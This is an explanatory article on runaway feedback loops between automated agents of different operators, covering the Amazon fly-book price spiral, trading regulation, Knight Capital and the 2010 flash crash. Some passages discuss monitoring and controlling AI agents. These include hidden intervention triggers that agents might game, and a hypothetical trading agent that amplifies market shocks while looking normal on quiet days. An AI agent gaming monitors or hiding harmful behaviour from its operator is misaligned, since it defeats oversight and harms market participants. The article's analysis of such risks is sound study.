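# Who notices runaway feedback between AI agents run by different operators

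## What a runaway loop between operators is

A runaway feedback loop between automated agents is a chain of reactions that grows each time it repeats. One firm's software responds to another's, and that response prompts the first to react again. Prices are the most familiar case, but trades, search rankings and messages can also escalate this way. A loop can form even when every program does exactly what its owner intended. The owners may share no contract or records, and may not know of each other, so it is often unclear who can notice the loop and who should be looking for it.

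A small and unusually well-documented case dates from April 2011. A postdoc in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 textbook by Peter Lawrence. Fifteen used copies were listed from $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recalls suspecting a joke, but both sellers were substantial businesses, one with more than 125,000 ratings in the past year. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

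Eisen kept watching and worked out the two pricing rules. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath probably wanted to have the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Bordeebook's aim is less obvious, since buyers should choose the cheaper of two identical books. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not own a copy and relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book from someone else, so it needed a price well above profnath's.

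The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, restoring the old ratio. Outsiders had spotted the problem when the price was $1.7 million, but it passed $23 million before either seller acted. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reported $976.98 the following Monday. Someone had changed the price but apparently left the pricing rules in place. Amazon and the two sellers did not respond to CNN's requests for comment.

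### The arithmetic of gain

Suppose bordeebook's price today is B. Profnath sets its price to 0.9983 × B, and bordeebook then sets its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B, or about 1.2684 × B. The loop's gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance, here about 1.2684. A runaway loop is a feedback loop whose gain stays above one, so disturbances keep growing until something stops them. Eisen similarly said that all it took was two sellers whose factors multiplied to more than one.

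After n rounds the price is B × 1.2684ⁿ. Nobody recorded the actual starting price, so this example assumes $100. The price reaches $127 after one round, $328 after five and about $1,080 after ten, which is high for a textbook but not newsworthy. After 30 rounds it is about $125,000. Reaching the peak, which is 236,987 times the starting price, takes about 52 rounds (log 236,987 / log 1.2684, or 12.376 / 0.2378). At one round a day, that is seven and a half weeks. Under the same assumptions, the loop had been running for about six weeks when Eisen's postdoc opened the page.

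The observed prices fit this model closely. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the more expensive copy at discovery as $2,198,177.95. Multiplying that price by the unrounded gain ten times gives a figure within about $50 of the recorded peak, and CNN reports that Eisen watched the prices for ten days, from 8 to 18 April.

With a gain below one, disturbances fade. Imagine that bordeebook had tied its price only partly to its rival's, charging $50 plus half of profnath's price, while profnath kept its own rule. The gain is then 0.5 × 0.9983, a little under one half, and both prices settle near $100. If a typing error adds $100 to bordeebook's price, the excess shrinks to about $50 after one round, $25 after two and less than a dollar after seven. Even a million-dollar error would be down to less than a dollar in 20 rounds. (A gain below one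 does not guarantee a sensible price, though. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17% have a gain of 0.9966 and nothing to anchor them, so their prices sink slowly towards zero unless one of them has set a floor.)

Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sold pricing software to Amazon sellers, told CNN that price ceilings and floors would easily have prevented the episode. A ceiling works because a seller who has reached it no longer responds to further rises. The seller's multiplier for those rises is then zero, which makes the gain of the whole loop zero.

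Most loops are harder to analyze than this one. The book had two sellers, fixed multipliers, public prices and one round a day, and Eisen could predict the next price to the fifth significant digit. He expected loops with more sellers to be harder to untangle. Gain can also drift, for instance with stock levels or the number of agents active at a given hour, so the gain of a loop that has been harmless for months may rise above one without any operator changing its settings. Loops can also form without software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, draws comparisons with bank runs and the 2008 mortgage crisis, when falling asset prices forced banks into sales that pushed prices down further.

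### Agents, operators and vantage points

An agent, in the broad sense, is software that observes its surroundings and acts on them without a person approving each step. Both a one-line pricing rule and a language model with access to tools qualify. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the word more narrowly in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They cover language models that plan, act, observe the result and repeat, though they acknowledge that rule-based automation runs in a similar cycle. The distinction matters for some questions, since a language model may respond to a rival's price in ways that nobody wrote down, but gain depends on how strongly each output moves the next one, whichever kind of agent produces it.

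The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and can change or stop it. On Amazon, the operator was the bookseller, even when another company had supplied the algorithm, which CNN reports was common.

A feedback loop is a chain of reactions in which an agent's output returns, through other agents, as part of its own input. Many such loops are useful. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes reinforcing feedback, which pushes a system further the way it is already going, from inhibiting feedback, which pushes it back. A system with both can reach an equilibrium, while one with only one kind tends to be unstable. One of the paper's examples is web text, which language models both learn from and add to, errors included. Quality can hold steady if people correct the errors before the next round of training, but if crawlers collect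 everything unchecked, each generation of models may learn from the mistakes of the last.

A party's vantage point is the set of records and signals that it can see. Profnath and bordeebook could each see their own rule, their own past prices and the other's listed price, but not the other's rule. Amazon ran the marketplace and presumably held the price history of both listings. Eisen had less data than any of them, but he worked out both multipliers within days from a public web page. Lack of data therefore explains little about why the loop lasted so long. It lasted because nobody who could stop it had a reason to look at the listings for an out-of-print book about flies.

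### Patterns that look similar

A steep line on a price chart can have other causes, and who can best detect or correct it depends on the cause.

Many agents may respond alike to one outside signal, which is a form of herding. If an optimistic forecast for renewable energy leads a hundred electricity-trading bots to buy, the price jumps. If nothing else happens, the episode ends once the bots have placed their orders, because their purchases have not given them a reason to buy more. In Darius and colleagues' longer version of this example, other traders buy because the price is rising, the trade press reports the trend, and the bots that read the news treat the reports as a new signal. They class all herding as reinforcing feedback, which seems right for these later steps but too broad for the first, where the agents share only a signal. A workable test is whether the buying would continue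 if every agent could still see the forecast but not the effects of anyone's trades. Herding on the forecast would continue, while a runaway loop would stop.

Reid and colleagues distinguish the two mechanisms, which they call "correlated decision-making at scale" and "substrate coupling", and show how one can set off the other. In their example, an energy retailer cuts its price slightly, and a large population of shopping agents switches to it at once. The retailer raises its price in response to the surge in demand, and the agents all move to whichever rival is now cheapest. That rival then raises its price too, so the agents' shared response to a signal becomes a loop in which customers keep moving from one supplier to the next.

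Collusion also involves feedback, but the price eventually stops rising. Pricing agents that observe one another may converge on a price above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite the German retail petrol market, where margins in areas with two or three competing stations rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Darius and colleagues describe such a climb as a self-reinforcing spiral, which is accurate while the price is rising. But the rise ends at something like the price a monopolist would choose, because going higher would lose more in sales than it gained in margin. Near that price, the feedback gain is below one. Collusion also makes money for the agents' operators, who therefore have little reason to complain, whereas neither bookseller stood to gain from a $23 million listing that no one would buy. An operator may well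 find evidence of a runaway loop in its own accounts, but is unlikely to find evidence of collusion there.

An error can also spread in one direction, when one agent produces a faulty output and the next accepts it as valid input. Reid and colleagues point to a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. The damage can grow along the chain, but it stops at the last agent because nothing returns to the planner to make the next plan worse. Repairing the first step therefore fixes the cause. A loop has no first step in this sense, and the $106.23 reset illustrates what happens when someone corrects the output but leaves the rules in place.

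### What an operator can see and stop

How much any one operator can do depends on the rules under which its agents interact with others. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance shared by any two agents in the system. An operator determines the tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, however capable they are.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It can read all the logs, map which agents influence which, test the whole system in a sandbox before release, and pause, roll back or shut down any part of it. If a loop forms, that organisation is responsible for all of it. It can still miss problems, because agents can act faster than reviewers can read, and the reasons for a decision may be scattered across several agents' records. Firms can also be wrong about which governance tier they are in. For example, once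 a customer sends a personal AI agent to a company's service desk, the system includes an agent that the company does not control.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under rules that they have negotiated among themselves or that a mediating party has set. Online marketplaces are an example, and Reid and colleagues cite pricing agents on Amazon. Each operator can fully inspect its own agents but can observe only the outward behaviour of other operators' agents, not their design, settings or current state. The operators' logs also remain separate unless someone has built a way to combine them. An operator may therefore have complete records of its own conduct and still be unable to see the wider pattern it contributes to. It can stop its own agents, but it cannot by itself reverse a commitment once another firm has acted on it.

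Reid and colleagues discuss amplifying loops and the 2010 flash crash on US stock markets under the heading "destabilising dynamics". Their remedies for this tier are compulsory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, and monitoring across the whole population of agents, with circuit breakers (rules that automatically halt or slow activity when it crosses a set limit). Both are measures for whoever runs the shared environment, and the list includes none for the individual operator.

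That is too pessimistic for the fly book. Either seller could have stopped the climb by capping its price, because each supplied one of only two multipliers. In a market with hundreds of agents, one operator's restraint would usually change the gain very little, so the assignment looks much more reasonable there. The number of agents in a loop probably matters as much as the tier.

In open environments, no central party governs. Agents meet through public infrastructure, and an operator may not know who is behind a counterparty, or whether the counterparty is an agent or a person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An operator can still cap its own agents' spending and rate of action, restrict them to infrastructure it trusts, and withdraw them. Beyond that, it depends on standards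 that others adopt voluntarily. Reid and colleagues observe that no platform sits between the participants, so by default nobody is positioned to observe the whole population or maintain the monitoring. To halt a cascade across several platforms, companies would have to decide jointly, but they have no forum for doing so, and it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered the halt.

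Much of the risk from runaway loops between operators is still ahead. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, even internally, and that most public-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that anomalies among interacting agents have so far been short-lived and have not caused catastrophic losses. It also points out that insurers price risk from past losses, and that a self-amplifying event could very quickly change the pattern of losses across a large population of agents. This record is only weak evidence about markets in which agents routinely deal with each other.

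### Where opinions divide

Most people who have written about the problem would involve several parties, but they disagree about who should have the main duty. Some would give it to each operator, who knows its own agents best and can stop them at once. Others would give it to the venue, meaning the exchange, marketplace or platform through which the agents meet, because its records cover both sides of a transaction. Others prefer public authorities that oversee whole markets, mainly because loops can cross from one venue to another. Still others look to shared service providers, the firms that supply models, payments, identity or hosting to many operators at once and may see connections that no single venue sees. The rest have less faith that anyone will notice, and favour delays, limits and ceilings that hold the gain below one whether or not somebody is watching.

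The choice among these views depends largely on three questions. The first is whether anyone can recognise a runaway loop early enough to act, given that its first rounds look like ordinary price changes. The second is whether agents built on language models amplify one another's moves or tend to damp them. The third is who should be held responsible for the harm, and in what shares, when no operator could see the whole loop, which is hard to decide even with only two booksellers.

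## The view that each operator should watch its own agents

Only an agent's operator knows what the agent is for. A bookseller would see at a glance that a $23 million price will not sell a book, while an exchange or a regulator sees the price and has to guess what the pricing software is meant to do. The operator can also stop its agent at once, without asking permission or negotiating for anyone else's data. Other parties would have serious difficulty getting the data they need, because firms guard their trading and pricing rules closely and competitors who share pricing plans risk breaking competition law.

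In a small market, one operator may be able to end a loop by withdrawing. Suppose that n sellers each adjust tomorrow's price to today's average, and that each adds b dollars when the average rises by $1. The average then rises by b dollars, so the gain of the loop is b, however many sellers there are. If one seller withdraws by fixing its price, only n − 1 of the n still react, and the gain drops to b(n − 1)/n. If b is 1.2, one withdrawal cuts the gain to 0.6 with two sellers and to 0.96 with five, so the loop dies out. With six sellers the gain drops to exactly one. With a hundred it drops only to 1.188, and 17 sellers would have to withdraw to bring it below one.

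### Accountability on the trading desk

Jonathan Hall applied this view to finance in *Monsters in the deep* (2024), a speech at the University of Exeter Business School. Hall is a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the stability of the UK financial system as a whole. He asked what would happen if neural networks chose and executed trading strategies themselves.

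Hall worried that such agents could be unpredictable and fail to adapt when conditions changed. In 2014, researchers had shown that changing a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network label it a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny change in prices might similarly switch a trading agent from buying to heavy selling, and a person watching would struggle to tell whether the agent had made an error or detected something real.

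Hall did not think that training could remove these problems completely, so he wanted every such agent to have internal stop limits and outside human oversight, including a kill switch. As on a human trading desk, "the buck stops with the manager". Hall held the manager responsible even for harm that occurs because a complex model behaves differently from the simplified explanation the manager relied on, since the manager chose that model over a simpler one. A firm that does not want that responsibility can use deep learning to search for trading signals and leave the trading itself to more predictable software, which Hall understood to be current practice.

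Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", published in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (the ready presence of buyers and sellers). Hall had described all three dangers in his 2024 speech, though he stressed then that he was describing a possible future rather than anything he saw in the market.

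The Bank's approach also starts with the operators. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to take any concern it spotted about AI in markets first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

### What trading law asks of operators

European law had turned much of this into specific duties years before Hall spoke. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and keep their systems from functioning "in a way that may create or contribute to a disorderly market". On a natural reading, "contribute to" means that a firm can fall short of this duty in a feedback loop even if its algorithm did what the firm intended and other firms supplied most of the reaction.

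A technical standard, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, sets out the required controls. Before release, the firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading and check that it does not behave in unintended ways or add to disorder when markets are under stress. It must then release the algorithm cautiously, limiting such things as order size and the number of instruments traded. Once the algorithm is live, the firm must block orders that fall outside set limits on price, value and volume, and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event. It also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it uses.

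The lesser-known throttle on repeated execution is the provision best suited to loops. After an algorithm has applied the same strategy a set number of times, the system must disable the algorithm until a designated member of staff turns it back on. An algorithm caught in a loop with a rival will tend to repeat itself, so it will eventually reach the limit even if nobody at the firm has noticed the rival or worked out what is going wrong.

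The testing duty is weaker against loops than it looks, because a firm does not have its rivals' current algorithms, which are the other half of any loop. It can replay old market data or simulate other traders. Hall proposed testing trading agents in sandboxes that contain several agents. This should catch some general tendencies to overreact, but the other agents in the sandbox would still be stand-ins for the rivals' real ones.

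The US Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, is narrower. It covers brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or provide it to customers. They must have automatic controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. Each firm must have direct and exclusive control over these filters, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The filters work well against a typing error or a broken program, but a feedback loop made up of ordinary orders, each of plausible size and within the firm's capital limit, could pass through all of them for some time.

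Neither set of rules reaches far beyond finance. The two booksellers had no comparable duty to test their pricing rules or cap their prices.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

The SEC brought its first case under the Market Access Rule against Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight's staff installed new code on the servers of its order router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders that opened on 1 August 2012. A technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had not used since 2003 but never deleted, and on the eighth server the flag still activated it.

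Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to market. It was supposed to stop once these filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the filled shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

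Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Engineers then made the crisis worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

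Knight's fault was more like a missing piece of inhibiting feedback than a loop between operators, because the count of filled shares should have returned to the server and stopped it. This is a favourable case for operator monitoring because the fault, the warnings and the growing position were all in Knight's own systems, and Knight had every financial reason to care. Even so, the fault affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so others bought and sold at prices distorted by a fault they could not see.

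More alerts would not necessarily have helped, since people stop reading alerts that are usually false. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a bank with 17 AI agents and an alarm for changes in how the agents reason. When the alarm's threshold was set by a common method, it flagged roughly 90% of the most important agents even though they were behaving normally. The false alarms disappeared once the researchers calibrated the threshold on the same statistic that the live monitor used. The percentage depends on the simulated set-up and does not indicate error rates in real banks, but calibrating on a different statistic is an easy mistake to make.

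Having a person approve every step would avoid the need for alarms, but it would make agents much slower. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in June 2026 that human approval is unlikely to be realistic for all agent actions, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

UK financial firms still closely control most of their agents. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions. Only 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

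The same survey weakens the claim that operators know their agents best. About 100 firms reported on themselves. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems they considered most important, yet only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from suppliers. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times report. Such an operator knows what it wants from the agent but may not know how the agent will react to something new. The supplier can also change the underlying model. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that an agent that passed every test yesterday may be running on different weights today, even if the bank has changed nothing.

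### Loops that a firm's own tests miss

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) distinguished direct feedback loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the data that will later train it, as when a recommender learns from clicks on items it chose to display. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other only through the outside world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews, so improving either one changes what users click and therefore what the other learns. The two systems can also belong to different companies, as with two investment companies whose stock-prediction models are not connected. An improvement or a bug in one model changes that company's trades, and the other company's model reacts to the resulting prices.

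The paper offered these as possibilities and did not measure how common they are. It explained that they are hard to find because each team can inspect its own code and data, but the link between the systems is in neither.

Firms usually check the effect of a change with an A/B test, in which they apply the change to a random half of their users and compare the two halves. This can miss a feedback loop entirely. Imagine a shop and a rival that both charge $10 for the same item. The shop loses 10% of its normal sales for every dollar its price is above the rival's and gains 10% for every dollar it is below. (The example ignores customers who stop buying altogether.) The shop tries a price of $11 on half its customers. Its average price is now $10.50, and the rival's software raises the rival's price to match. Customers who see the $10 price buy 5% more than usual and those who see $11 buy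 5% less, so the test indicates that charging $11 reduces sales by about 10%.

If the shop then raises the price to $11 for everyone, the rival follows to $11 and the shop loses no sales. The test did not predict this because the rival's reaction affected both halves equally, so it cancelled out when the shop compared them. A manager who sees better results than the test predicted has good reason to try $12. An operator can therefore help to drive a loop even while carefully testing each step.

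Rules for internal oversight of models have a similar gap. Banks keep an inventory of their models and validate each one. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that traditional practice does not cover agents that pass their individual tests but produce an unintended result together. They propose recording which agents depend on which, so that one agent's failure automatically blocks every agent downstream. In their simulation, when one agent failed, the six that relied on it were blocked and the other ten kept running.

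That would help with errors that spread through one bank, but much less with a loop between banks. The map is a graph designed so that no chain of dependencies returns to its starting point, although the paper acknowledges that hidden loops can exist in such a graph. A loop through a competitor would leave the bank as a trade and come back as market data, and nothing in the bank's inventory would connect the two.

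### Looking for a loop in one's own records

A better test is to change the price for all customers at random times and record what rivals do next. The timing must be random because when two sellers' prices have risen together in the past, either may have followed the other, or both may have followed wholesale costs. A randomly timed change can't have been caused by a rival's price or by wholesale costs, so if the rival's price consistently changes afterwards, the rival must be reacting to the seller's change.

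How long this takes depends heavily on the number of sellers. Return to the market in which n sellers each follow the average price with reaction strength b. A $1 change by one seller moves the average by 1/n dollars, so each rival responds by only b/n dollars. Let s be the typical size of the random changes and σ the typical size of a rival's price movements for unrelated reasons, both as standard deviations. After N observations, the estimated response has a standard error of about σ/(s√N). A common threshold for detection is that the response should be two standard errors from zero:

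b/n = 2σ/(s√N), which gives N = (2nσ/bs)².

In the table, b = 1 and σ = s, so the seller's random changes are about as large as the background noise. The last column shows the best case, in which the seller watches all its rivals and their noise is unrelated, so averaging across them removes most of it.

| Sellers | Observations needed, watching one rival | Time at one a day | Observations needed, averaging all rivals |
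|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | about two weeks | 16 |
| 5 | 100 | over three months | 25 |
| 10 | 400 | 13 months | 44 |
| 100 | 40,000 | about 110 years | 404 |

Averaging across sellers helps a great deal, but the best case assumes that their noise is independent. Wholesale costs, holidays and news move many sellers' prices together, and averaging can't remove noise that sellers share. With 100 sellers, a correlation of 0.1 between their noise raises the number of observations needed from 404 to about 4,400.

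The calculation also assumes that every seller has equal weight in the average and reacts in proportion, that rivals react before the next observation, that noise is independent from one observation to the next, and that b stays constant. A market leader whose price counts for more than 1/n would need fewer observations. A real response of exactly two standard errors would pass the threshold only about half the time, and detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many observations.

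A seller that doubles the size of its random price changes needs only a quarter as many observations. But with 100 sellers, a firm watching one rival would need random changes 50 times as large as the ordinary noise to finish in 16 observations. Customers pay these prices, so few firms would approve changes that large.

Fast markets are more promising because 40,000 observations, at one a second, take about 11 hours, less than two US trading days. Hall noted that some high-frequency algorithms already submit small orders and observe the response. Firms use these algorithms to predict other traders' orders and profit from them, but they could use much the same data to measure how strongly the market reacts to their own agents.

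Even a clear response does not establish that a loop will run away, because rivals respond to one another in nearly every healthy market. The danger begins only when b exceeds 1. Distinguishing a b of 1.1 from 1 requires an estimate ten times as precise as distinguishing a b of 1 from zero, and therefore 100 times as many observations. A seller watching one rival would need 1,600 observations in a market of two sellers and 4 million in a market of a hundred, and b may well have changed by the time the seller has collected them. The gain of the whole loop is b regardless of the number of sellers, so a larger market can be just as unstable even though its instability is much harder for each seller to measure.

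Tests on an operator's own records are therefore worth running when the operator has only a few rivals or trades very often. An online shop with dozens of competitors and one price change a day would learn very little from them.

### When every operator protects itself

Few supporters of operator duties think those duties are enough. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to work out the limits of what they can control, as well as which controls to apply. Hall thought his committee would have to monitor the market as a whole, and wanted stress tests that covered the entire system. According to Business Quarter, the committee's November 2026 assessment warned that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if every system operated as intended.

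Some operators may also prefer not to look for problems in their own agents. Hall imagined a trading agent called Flo that makes money by predicting other traders' orders. Flo might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start to amplify shocks, while behaving normally on quiet days. Its operator would mostly see good results. Hall wanted firms to test for such tendencies, but a firm has little incentive to look hard for reasons to switch off a profitable agent. Knight's case was different because its own shareholders bore the loss.

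Operators' safeguards can even strengthen a loop. Hall pointed out that firms with similar risk-management and stop-loss practices may act alike, and cited flash crashes in which high-frequency firms set off a self-reinforcing wave of selling. A stop-loss rule sells a holding once its price has fallen by a set amount. This is sensible for one firm, but the sale pushes the price down further, which adds to the loop's gain. A price ceiling reduces the gain, and a kill switch can raise or reduce it. The switch stops the firm's own reactions, but if the firm was buying, fewer orders remain to absorb other firms' sales, so each sale moves the price further. A risk manager can set the firm's own limits, but usually cannot find out how many other firms have set theirs at nearly the same level.

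## The view that the exchange or platform should watch

An exchange can often tell how many firms are due to sell at nearly the same price, because it has the price, size and owner of each stop order placed with it before the order takes effect. It can't see the stop-loss rules that firms keep in their own software, but it receives every order those rules produce, from every firm and in sequence, and it can halt trading for all of them at once.

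Giving the duty to the venue also avoids much of the secrecy problem, because firms already send it their orders and none has to show its rules to a competitor. The venue can act without knowing what any agent is for. Amazon could have held back a textbook listed at a hundred times its usual price without understanding either bookseller's strategy. If the price began near $100, as in the earlier example, a hold at that point would have ended the climb about a month before the peak.

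### A map of who influences whom

The view across all participants matters most when a loop runs through more than two of them. Suppose three sellers each add 60 cents to their price for every dollar that either rival adds. If all three prices rise by a dollar, each seller responds to two rivals and adds $1.20, then $1.44 in the next round, so the gain is 1.2 per round. Someone who studied only one pair at a time would conclude that the market was stable, because if one seller adds a dollar, the other adds 60 cents, the first responds with 36 cents, and the increases soon die out.

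An interaction graph can record this. Each agent is a point, and the weight on an arrow from one agent to another is how much the second moves when the first moves by one unit. If the weights are written as a matrix W, a disturbance x becomes Wx after one round and Wⁿx after n rounds. An eigenvalue of W is the factor by which W multiplies a particular pattern of disturbance, and disturbances grow if the largest eigenvalue, ignoring its sign, is above one. For the three sellers, the largest eigenvalue is 1.2, and its pattern is all three prices rising together.

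Measuring how strongly agents influence each other is harder than mapping which agents could influence which. A hundred agents form 9,900 ordered pairs, and the venue's records show who moved after whom, not whether one agent caused the other to move. But the venue, unlike any seller, controls what each agent sees. It could wait a random few seconds before showing one seller's new price to rivals. If the rivals' price changes shift by the same delay, they are responding to that price. This test would cost customers far less than the large random price changes a seller would need to make.

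Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) include interaction graphs in a broader plan for market-level monitoring, set out in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their main worry is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do. They think it might first appear as a network of limited agents that combine their skills, and that people might not recognise it at once. They would therefore have agents trade inside a controlled market. To enter, an agent would need an unforgeable identifier tied to a verified legal owner, and its transactions and decisions would go into a log that nobody could alter.

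Software would watch this market continuously, since agents may interact far more often than human overseers could follow. It would track transactions, dependencies and flows of information, and search the interaction graph for groups of agents that were forming an "intelligence core". Tomašev and colleagues propose the graph for that purpose rather than for finding price loops, but the same records would serve for both. Many runaway loops would also produce a rapid increase in transactions between agents, which is one of their suggested alarms. The response would start with higher transaction costs or a limit on how often particular agents could act, and could extend to a pause of all non-essential activity. Analysts would then work out what had happened before the market fully reopened.

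They also want some of the conditions that trigger intervention to stay hidden and change over time. If agents know that an alarm goes off at 1,000 transactions a minute, they may settle at 999. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target.

If the triggers are hidden, however, a trader who can't tell when the market will pause can't plan for being stuck with a position, and may rush to leave early, which adds to the selling. Exchanges have argued for the opposite policy. After the 2010 flash crash, Terrence Duffy, then executive chairman of CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, told a Senate subcommittee that market users needed clear and transparent rules (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). A venue could reasonably publish the limits that halt trading and hide those that only start an investigation.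 Secrecy also matters less for accidental loops than for manipulation, because their operators are not trying to avoid detection.

Nobody has built the whole system, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of its parts still need development. The better evidence about venues therefore comes from existing markets.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell about 5% within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reconstructed the sequence of events in a joint report. Some of their account rests on early work in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who had access to the CFTC's record of every trade by account. All times below are Eastern.

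Traders were already nervous that day, partly because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), part of Duffy's group. The fund company's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

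This rule created a feedback loop through trading volume. If other traders passed the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. On its own, that loop was probably weak. If each contract the program sold led to k further trades within the minute, the program would sell 0.09 × (1 + k) contracts in the next minute, so k would have to exceed ten before its sales could grow without outside help. The loop through prices turned out to be more dangerous.

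High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold much for long, bought some of the first E-mini contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets, also bought some. They then sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which spread the selling to the share market. The high-frequency traders soon began selling too, and between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-mini fell about 3%.

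The high-frequency traders then dealt mainly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly 49% of the total volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Despite the heavy trading, almost no new buyers were coming in. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

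In Duffy's account, selling by several firms then pushed the price down to 1,062 points. That triggered a stop order to sell 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,060.25 and triggered further stop orders. These took it to 1,059, where another 150-contract stop order pushed it to 1,056. There were more stop orders below that price. With hardly any buyers left, each sale lowered the price enough to trigger the next. The final 12.75-point drop took about half a second.

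At that moment a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard takes effect when executing stop orders would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was six points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match any. New buyers arrived. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

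Many individual shares continued to fall, because they traded on several venues and CME ran none of them. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that moved too sharply, but brokers' systems then sent orders to other venues that had no such rule. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 about 83 seconds after the New York exchange slowed trading. Accenture, which had traded near $40, sold for one cent 104 seconds after the slowdown. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

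Duffy blamed this on inconsistent rules between share-trading venues. His explanation fits Procter & Gamble and Accenture better than 3M, the third share he named. By CME's own times, 3M hit its low almost five minutes before the New York exchange intervened. A rule for halting the whole share market also existed, but at that hour it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow had lost just under 10%.

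### How long the explanation took

CME's safeguard could work without anyone understanding the crash. The software compared a price movement with a six-point limit, which would have been the same whether the cause was a typing error, a manipulator or a war. People took much longer to work out what had happened, including those who had CME's records.

Four days later, CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) said that its share-index futures had traded in an orderly way and that CME saw nothing to suggest that trading algorithms on its exchanges had caused the fall. CME instead suspected the mismatched rules of the share-trading venues. On 20 May, Duffy told the senators that staff had examined a period containing more than 3 million system messages and found no improper or illegal activity by market participants.

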